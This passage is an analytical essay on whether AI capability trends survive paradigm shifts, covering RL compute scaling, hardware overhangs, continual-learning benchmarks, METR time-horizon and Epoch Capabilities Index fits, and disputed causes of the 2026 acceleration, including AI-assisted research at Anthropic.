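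Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord estimates slopes from only a few points, and that a better algorithm can change the slope. At much smaller scales, a method called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of a common alternative on comparable tests. If so, b is specific to the RL method and date, and Ord's factor of 10,000 could be far too high for later models.

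It is also unclear whether the RL trend line stays straight. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits RL performance with a curve that flattens at a ceiling, which differs between methods. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits both a straight line and a flattening curve to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model, then compares both with results up to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two shapes were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming flattened out. Predictions held up well on mathematics tests but were less reliable for programming and planning. In April 2026, Meta reported a straight line for its model Muse Spark, but only on the problems the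 model was training on.

Users pay part of the cost of a new paradigm. In one pair of Anthropic models that Ord examined, most of the improvement from reasoning training came from chains of thought about 30x longer, which users pay for every time they use the model. Epoch AI responds that the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, at about a third of the price. At the rates Epoch AI gives, a 30x rise in cost would disappear in one and a half to two years. Until then, a trend in what the best model can do at any price would overstate what most people can afford to use it for.

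### Hardware that is already there

A compute overhang makes G unusually large for a limited time. Reasoning training had such an overhang because companies had built their data centres for pretraining and were using very little of that capacity for RL. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for the RL stage of R1-Zero as for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

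Ord's estimates show how such a period ends. If 1,000,000x more RL compute equals 100x more pretraining compute, each tenfold increase in RL compute is equivalent to about 2.2x more pretraining compute. The table compares this with the growth in total training cost.

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Growth in total training compute | Worth as much as this growth in pretraining compute |
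|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09x | 2.2x |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8x | 2.2x |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x | 2.2x |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2x | 2.2x |

While RL uses a small share of training compute, each step up in RL adds almost nothing to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, each further step takes far more compute than its gains justify. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord estimates that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need five years of the world's electricity if it came from RL alone.

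The length of the fast period depends on how much hardware is waiting. If a method starts with 1/K of the available compute and its use of compute grows by a factor of R a year, while the available compute grows by a factor of H, it catches up after

years = log K / (log R − log H)

R1-Zero's RL stage used about a 27th of its pretraining compute. If RL compute grows 100-fold a year and available compute grows 3.5-fold, RL compute would catch up in about a year. With a thousandfold starting gap, which Byrnes expects for brain-like AI, catching up would take about two years. If developers could go straight to full scale, they would skip this period and the trend would show a jump.

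The old trend is too low during a hardware overhang, while systems in the new paradigm are still scaling up to use existing hardware. A new line fitted to this fast period will be too high afterward, because the extra growth is temporary. The old trend stays accurate only if the first systems of the new paradigm already use most of the hardware that exists.

It is hard to predict when an overhang will end. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord guessed in February that companies could still expand RL about 10x before it matched pretraining, then another 10x. He expected a bit of slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. Progress has instead sped up in 2026, partly because pretraining began to improve quickly again, so his estimate for RL may still be right. Like Alexander, he allows that new paradigms may keep arriving in time to sustain the long-run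 trend.

### The head start from human text

Reasoning training starts from a pretrained model, so it keeps the head start that the model got from human text. The Interconnects newsletter article *How to scale RL* suggests thinking of RL scaling laws as a way to extract the most performance from a given base model.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much RL adds to the strategies a model already has. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions both before and after training a model with RL on mathematics problems. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so the model had mostly narrowed its choices to strategies it was already using. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in any of the 16 earlier ones. Some of those strategies may be new, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 samples.

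A paradigm that didn't use human text would start at a much lower level of ability. If ability depended only on the information that training provides, getting 10,000 times less information per operation would delay the paradigm by 3.3 years at Greenblatt's rate of 16-fold a year (log 10,000 / log 16). Extrapolating the old trend would overestimate its ability during those years. It might underestimate its ability later, because such a system could pass the human level without slowing down, as AlphaZero did. Greenblatt expects developers to avoid the slow start by mixing in imitation, but Byrnes doubts this would work.

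### What developers can carry over

A new paradigm may not be able to use all the algorithmic gains counted in effective compute. Greenblatt guesses that these gains multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, which comes to about 1,800 over five years. A method that could use none of those five years of gains would start 2.7 years behind the trend.

The real loss would probably be smaller. Among the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested separately, some of the most useful were better ways to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range and to adjust its weights. Any method that still trains a large neural network step by step could probably keep these. It could also keep the chips and much of the software that links them. But carefully filtered web text would be of little use to a method that learned from video.

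Developers would also have to work out how to scale the new method. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Later researchers found this was wrong, partly because the experiments were small, and the better "Chinchilla" rule appeared only two years later. Such know-how can save a lot of compute. Meta said that Muse Spark matched the abilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, which is at least ten months of progress at Greenblatt's rate, with no change of paradigm.

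If little carries over from the old paradigm, extrapolating its trend overestimates the new method's capabilities at first. The new method may then improve unusually fast, because its developers have not yet made the easy improvements.

### How small a useful test can be

Some ideas can be shown to work in a small experiment, while others need an enormous one. Suppose a company sets aside 10²⁶ operations for testing new ideas, and each idea has a one in a thousand chance of working. If a test takes 10²² operations, the company can try 10,000 ideas and will almost certainly find one that works. If a test takes 10²⁵, it can try only ten and has about a 1% chance of finding one.

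Small tests can also mislead. In the example at the start of this section, the new method is 25 points behind at today's scale but 50 points behind at a hundredth of that scale, so a university group that tested it at the smaller scale would probably give up. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms could make small models worse and large models better, and conclude that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover as well as to use.

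If a new method works on very little hardware, as Byrnes expects his to, thousands of groups can try to develop it. Somebody should find it sooner, and far more hardware than it needs will already exist, so the old trend will underestimate progress. Only a few companies can try to develop a method that works only at large scale. The old trend can hold during their search if the old method keeps improving, but it will overestimate progress if the old method stalls. Outsiders would also get less warning, because there would be few weak public versions to notice.

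### Learning after release

The formula for ability describes a system on the day of its release. A system that keeps learning while people use it has a second source of progress that E does not measure. If two systems score the same at release but only one gains half a point a week in use, that system is 26 points ahead after a year, which equals about 21 months of progress on the old trend. A chart of release scores would still show the two as equal.

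The historical trend across releases still holds if a system loses everything it has learned at the end of each session. If companies collect what their systems learn and build it into the next release, the trend continues with a steeper slope. If systems keep some of what they learn but companies don't build it into the next release, the trend is accurate for new systems but underestimates systems that have been in use for months.

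### Measures that developers already push

Christiano's point that progress can jump in neglected fields also applies to neglected measures, such as how efficiently labs use RL compute. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when o1 and o3 came out, because it was cheap. That would leave room for large improvements once the cost mattered.

RL has also widened the gap between measures. Ord points out that RL mainly improves checkable skills that companies care enough about to train, so benchmark scores now represent a model's other abilities less well than they did before reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. On many other kinds of task, one model improved while the other got worse, and a trend in mathematics scores would not have predicted either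 result.

A new paradigm might therefore leave the most popular benchmarks close to their trends and cause a jump in something that few people measure.

### Direction of error for each difference

| Difference | The old trend holds if | Otherwise the old trend is |
|---|---|---|
| Compute converts into ability at a different rate | The slopes are similar | Too low if the new slope is steeper, too high if it is flatter and the old method has stalled |
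| Hardware is waiting for the new method | The first systems already use most of it | Too low during the catch-up; a line fitted to the catch-up is too high afterwards |
| The new method cannot learn from human text | Developers can build it on a pretrained model | Too high at first, perhaps too low beyond the human level |
| Earlier algorithms, data and software do not carry over | Most of them still apply | Too high until developers have replaced them |
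| The method works at a very small scale | There is little hardware left over to expand it | Too low after the discovery |
| The method works only at a very large scale | The old method improves during the search | Too high until the discovery |
| Systems learn after release | They lose what they learn, or tests include it | Too low for systems in long use |
| Developers have neglected the measure | They have already spent heavily on it | Too low for that measure |

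The errors can cancel out. Starting without human text may cause a method to fall behind, while a large overhang may let it catch up, so a chart of the best systems might show little sign of either effect.

### Continual learning as a test case

Continual learning is the speculated paradigm that researchers have studied most closely in 2026. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Learning in Transition* that older research assumed a model learns in a separate training stage before release, stores what it learns in its weights (its adjustable internal numbers), and learns from data already collected. The main obstacle was "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task destroys earlier abilities. Many newer systems leave the weights unchanged and store their experience outside the model, in notes or files of reusable skills.

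Adding plain knowledge to a model by updating its weights seems to be getting easier. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports on six models that continued pretraining on text from after their original cutoff date. Five of them also became more accurate on questions about the period before the cutoff, so they had not forgotten it. Fine-tuning a model on one task after another is riskier. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which both knowledge and reasoning deteriorated as such training went on, and larger models deteriorated more, within a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

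*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods on the same sequences of tasks. Methods that only rewrite the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. RL that continued during use was best at taking in changed facts, but unreliable scores easily disrupted it. No method was best at everything, and the paper concludes that continual learning is several abilities rather than one.

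To find out how much systems learn from experience, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same series of problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh each time. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and somebody reorganises the database halfway through. The benchmark measures

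gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward with experience, r₀ is the reward without it, and r_max is the highest possible reward. The best system gained 25.4%. If it earned 40% of the maximum when starting afresh, that would take it to about 55%. It did this by keeping the whole record of its earlier attempts in view, and most systems with a dedicated memory did worse. Some also clung to early conclusions after feedback had shown them to be wrong. The researchers did not test any method that changes the weights.

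The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses 120 "ladders" of five work assignments each, in which a system has to pass one level to reach the next. The models' weights stay fixed, but the systems can keep notes. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the ladders. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the ladders, so the results are close to what one would see with no learning. However, later levels may be harder, which would hide some learning. Feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but a second attempt can help without any lasting learning. Newer models have come out since both tests.

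Several rows of the table support extrapolating the old trend here. These methods start from pretrained language models, so they keep the head start from human text and most of the earlier algorithms and software. University groups can also afford to try them, since a run of *Continual Learning Bench* cost between about $8 and $63. Weak versions are already public, and their gains so far have been modest. Together, these factors make a sudden jump in release scores less likely.

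Forgetting could change that picture, because methods that work in small models may fail in large ones. Companies already run their models for enormous numbers of users, so a method that learned reliably from use could draw on a great deal of experience at once. This overhang of experience could make progress fast for a time, even with the same amount of hardware.

Nobody knows how experience improves ability, either. A stronger model does not necessarily learn more from it. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% on *Continual Learning Bench*, and the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, although the margins of error overlap. If ability at release and learning in use improve independently, the long record of release scores is little help in forecasting the latter.

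A forecaster could keep the old trend for scores at release and separately estimate how much systems improve afterwards, but there would be almost no historical data for the second estimate. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five continual-learning benchmarks for language-model agents, two from 2025 and three from 2026.

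## What reasoning training did to the trends

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Researchers have comparable measurements from before and after that date, so they can check how well earlier trends predicted later results.

### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to models from GPT-2 to o3 and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The reasoning model o3 was above the line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, but the researchers had little confidence in this recent trend because it depended on only seven leading models. They also warned that training models to act as agents would probably speed up the trend.

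Extrapolating the long-run trend put the arrival of AI that can do month-long software tasks in about mid-2029. Extrapolating the recent trend gave an even chance that it would arrive in late 2026 or 2027, about two years earlier.

In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on its enlarged set of tasks. This table gives the doubling times in days, with intervals in brackets where METR gave them.

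| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 a year, doubling every 131 days by about 7, and doubling every 89 days by about 17. The fit since 2019 shows little of this change because it averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones.

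The two columns cover mostly the same models, but METR re-measured only 14 of the original 33. For models from before 2023, it used the old estimates. On the enlarged task set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Both columns show the acceleration, but its size depends on which tasks METR chose.

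### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so it is a useful check on METR's result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted these records with a single straight line, then with two connected lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it.

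A hinged line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters, so the researchers compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The hinged line was about 13 times better supported on one criterion and about 6 times on the other. When they resampled the data and repeated the comparison, the hinged line scored better about 90% and 80% of the time, respectively.

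The size and timing of the speed-up are less certain. The 90% intervals are 1.3x to 3.1x for its size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date the trend changed. The researchers did not test a curve that steepens gradually, so their result supports an acceleration but does not show that it was abrupt.

### A break that seems to come too early

Even the latest date in that interval falls before OpenAI released o1-preview. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes the same puzzle in the time-horizon data, where the best-fitting hinge fell in February or March 2024. The post refits the trend thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, and 95% of the hinges came before mid-May 2024. Several models without long chains of thought also lay on the faster line.

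Part of the answer may be the method. The two lines have to meet, so if a new paradigm brings a step up as well as a steeper slope, the fit can only reproduce the step by starting the steep line early. The new line meets the old one

lead / (new slope − old slope)

years before the new models appear, where the lead is how far they start above the old line. Gemini 1.5 Pro held the ECI record in May 2024 with 132.3 points. At the old rate, the record would have reached 137.0 by 17 December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. That model scored 142.3, so its lead was 5.2 points, and 5.2 / 7.1 is about nine months. A hinged fit would therefore put the break in late March 2024, close to the date that Epoch AI found. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so the close agreement is partly luck.

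Companies may also have used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models with long chains of thought. A reader of the post pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming, where it kept up with o1. If so, the new paradigm began to affect the trend before it had a public name.

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that steepen gradually predicted nearly as well, so the growth rate is uncertain.

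The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its scores best. Companies had not aimed their RL at such conditions, which may explain why the line did not steepen, but only about a year of the data predates reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reasoning training best.

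OpenAI's ECI scores rose by about 6 points a year between two non-reasoning models, GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and by about 12 points a year between two reasoning models, o1 and GPT-5. GPT-4's score is very uncertain, but these figures suggest that non-reasoning models were still improving, though more slowly than the old trend.

Between May and December 2024 the record rose by 10 points in just under seven months. At the old rate that would have taken a little over fourteen months, so reasoning training had put the trend about seven months ahead by the end of the year. That lead is noticeable on a chart, but it is far smaller than the jump of several years that some people expect from a new paradigm. The steeper slope that followed mattered more. The Redwood Research essay of May 2025 called the time horizon "surprisingly smooth" over this period. There was indeed no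 great jump, but the rate of growth increased.

### What the old line would have cost a forecaster

Suppose that a forecaster in mid-2024 had extended the old trends to late November 2025. The best time horizon then belonged to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 19 minutes on METR's original tasks, and 522 days passed between its release and that of Claude Opus 4.5. With a doubling every 207 days, the forecast is

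18.7 × 2^(522 / 207) ≈ 107 minutes

METR measured 289 minutes. The forecast does not depend much on the starting point, since starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives 105 minutes. The table also includes the ECI and METR's enlarged set of tasks, for which the forecast has to start from that GPT-4 version.

| Measure | Starting value | Old rate | Forecast for Nov 2025 | Measured | Models passed the forecast in |
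|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 132.3 | 8.3 points a year | 144.7 | 154.0 | April 2025 |
| Time horizon, original tasks | 19 minutes | Doubling in 207 days | 1 h 47 min | 4 h 49 min | July 2025 |
| Time horizon, enlarged set | 3.6 minutes | Doubling in 207 days | 44 min | 5 h 20 min | February 2025, or earlier |

On the ECI, the forecaster would have predicted a gain of 12.4 points, but the real gain was 21.7. The 9.3-point difference equals about 13 months of progress at the old rate. On METR's original tasks, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.7, or about 10 months of progress. On the enlarged set, the factor is about 7, because the new tasks lowered the starting value and raised the final one.

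Faster rates from the published intervals would still have produced forecasts that were too low. Growth of 11 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's range for the period before the break, gives an ECI score of 148.7. A doubling every 166 days gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 45 minutes. The calculation also gives the forecaster an advantage, because METR had not yet invented the time horizon in mid-2024, and Kwa and colleagues' 207-day doubling time already includes some of the faster models.

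METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours, and the forecast falls just below it. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in different models' time horizons tend to go in the same direction because they come from the choice of tasks, so they trust the slope more than any single point.

The old line may have been nearly right for tasks that a model completes reliably. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, about the same as older models. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% were usually four to six times shorter than at 50% and doubled at nearly the same rate. By that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have started at about 3 to 5 minutes, and the old line would have reached 18 to 28 minutes by November 2025. This estimate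 is rough, however, and a reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, judged from METR's chart that recent models were above the old line at 80% as well.

### Forecasts of a surge in 2025

Some people expected far more from reasoning training than the earlier trend implied. DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on the RL phase of its reasoning model R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* argued in early 2025 that much better results should follow soon as companies increased their RL compute.

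In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. He says this could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks. He saw no very large jumps, although companies had greatly increased their RL and several had trained models much larger than GPT-4.

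The surge forecast of eight hours was too high by a factor of 3.5, or 1.8 doublings. The old trend line gave about 75 minutes for the same month. This was too low by 0.9 doublings, so it was closer. On the enlarged set of tasks, the surge forecast is closer, because GPT-5's time horizon rises to 3.6 hours and the old line's forecast falls to about half an hour. A growth rate between the two would have given a better forecast than either.

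Greenblatt measured a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He noted that the data also fitted a one-time gain when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to the historical rate. He therefore forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years, and lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

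The new forecast was too cautious. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on the enlarged set gives about 7.5 hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The eight-hour time horizon arrived about six months later than in Greenblatt's fast scenario.

One such measurement is weak evidence, though. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes Greenblatt's 7.5 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

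Greenblatt changed his mind again in spring 2026. He put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months and raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. He explained in a Redwood Research post that he had expected the time horizon on easily checked programming tasks that need no new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but came to think it was about 20 times as long. The trend he had been following thus understated progress on the kind of work that reasoning training suits best.

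### Forecasts of a slowdown

Others thought the faster pace could not last, because companies were increasing RL compute much faster than they were building data centres. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that RL compute was growing about 10x every three to five months, while the compute for the largest training runs grew only about 4x a year. At these rates, RL compute would catch up within perhaps a year, and reasoning models might then improve more slowly. The same month, Greenblatt also expected RL to use up the spare compute soon.

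The catch-up formula from the previous section gives a range of dates. Growth of 10x every four months is 1,000x a year. Epoch AI put the RL stage of R1 at about 20% of its pretraining compute, much more than the 3.75% estimated for R1-Zero. A gap of 5x closes in

log 5 / (log 1,000 − log 4) ≈ 0.3 years

and a gap of 1,000x, the largest that the researchers considered likely, closes in about 1.25 years. The slowdown should then have begun some time between autumn 2025 and summer 2026.

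In a later version of the forecast, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly 10x growth a year, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years at the faster rate bring 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the slower one. So even if the slowdown came, time horizons would stay about 10 times longer than on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

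Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, stayed close to the long-run trend and did not assume a slowdown. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few because recent growth seemed faster. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 made this prediction look much too low, and she raised it to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The forecasters behind *AI 2027* had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months, but two of them lowered it to 4 and 4.5 months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

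The slowdown had not come by October 2026, when Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Renewed gains from pretraining may have hidden a slowdown in RL. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* saw a possible sign of this at 80% reliability. Growth there seemed to return to its earlier rate after o3, and even Opus 4.6 lay on the same straight line as o3 and GPT-5.2. According to the post, a few more data points were needed before calling this a trend, because the chart for 50% reliability showed no such slowdown.

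## The acceleration of 2026 and its disputed causes

AI progress sped up in 2026, although many forecasters had expected the gains from reasoning training to fade. METR and OpenAI published three sets of measurements of the speedup in November 2026. Researchers disagree about its causes, and so about whether the older, slower trends will return.

### Three measurements

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had added harder tasks to its test suite, including some that would take people far longer than the old tasks and others that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours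 on the new tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour time horizon. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for error in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

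However, a doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no faster than the doubling times of 89 and 109 days that METR found in January for models released since 2024. Growth in the time horizon had already sped up before 2026 and kept its pace, so the 2026 rate is not a new trend break.

OpenAI's log-perplexity record, the second measurement, does show a new break. It covers 13 base models, meaning pretrained models before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected lines to the record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate it falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the old rate was close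 to zero.

The third measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and included unreleased Anthropic models. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

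Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

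Outsiders cannot check the study properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

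### How one paradigm took over from another

The OpenAI record also clarifies what happened in 2024 and 2025, when reasoning training became the main source of progress. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's log-perplexity curve alongside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, lists the figures he gave for four OpenAI models.

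| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o with almost the same log-perplexity, but its ability was 22 points higher, a gain of about 24 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same log-perplexity show a smaller gain, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

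A chart of AI capability therefore shows no gap where pretraining stalled. This is the best evidence so far for Greenblatt's and Alexander's view that a trend can outlast the method behind it. But reasoning training started from models that pretraining had already made capable, so this evidence cannot show what would happen if a new method had to start without them.

Pretraining had also not reached a ceiling. GPT-4.5 had a much better log-perplexity in February 2025 than o3 had two months later, but OpenAI built its next models on weaker bases. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scores much like GPT-4.5. So the first part of the 2026 improvement only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had reached a year earlier.

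A forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed the gains from reasoning training, then been surprised again in 2026, when the pretraining trend became seven times steeper. The slopes of overall ability measures changed by a factor of two or less. Trends that combine several sources of progress have been much easier to extrapolate than the trend of a single paradigm.

Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. The model that began to produce important mathematics had a log-perplexity of about 0.76. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range five to six months after that model, compared with roughly three to four years at the old rate of 0.022.

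### AI systems doing AI research

METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, and stresses that this number is very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

There is little public evidence for the 80% figure. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered quickly and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research on its own.

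An earlier METR experiment suggests the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to speed up an already highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The experiment did not include Anthropic's stronger models.

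AI cannot have caused a change that began before it was good enough to help, and METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. A new model's effect on progress is also delayed, because researchers need time to learn to use it and their work takes time to end up in the next model. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks the true speed-up was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

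Even if METR is right about the cause, the faster pace may not last. In the growth model that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is research effort. If E includes the work that AI does, and λ is 0.5 and β is 1 for illustration, AI help that quadruples E immediately doubles the rate of improvement. But the rate falls back as A grows. In the end A is only twice as high as it would have been, about three months of progress at Greenblatt's rate of 16x a year. The pace stays faster only if AI's contribution keeps multiplying.

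Using figures from OpenAI, dprkay estimates that the company's heaviest AI users among researchers doubled their spending between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day each. dprkay expects that this spending can double only a few more times before the cost becomes untenable. Better models would still raise the value of each dollar.

Other leading companies give different accounts. OpenAI attributes its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or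 contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if the change was very recent. However, an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and a company that is releasing models quickly has reasons to describe its research as accelerating.

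### Late arrivals, compute and measurement

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks the break in Anthropic's trend is the speed-up from reasoning training, which appeared across the industry in 2024 but later at Anthropic. If Anthropic adopted reasoning training more slowly, its slope before October 2025 would be too low to serve as a baseline, and catching up would look like a new acceleration.

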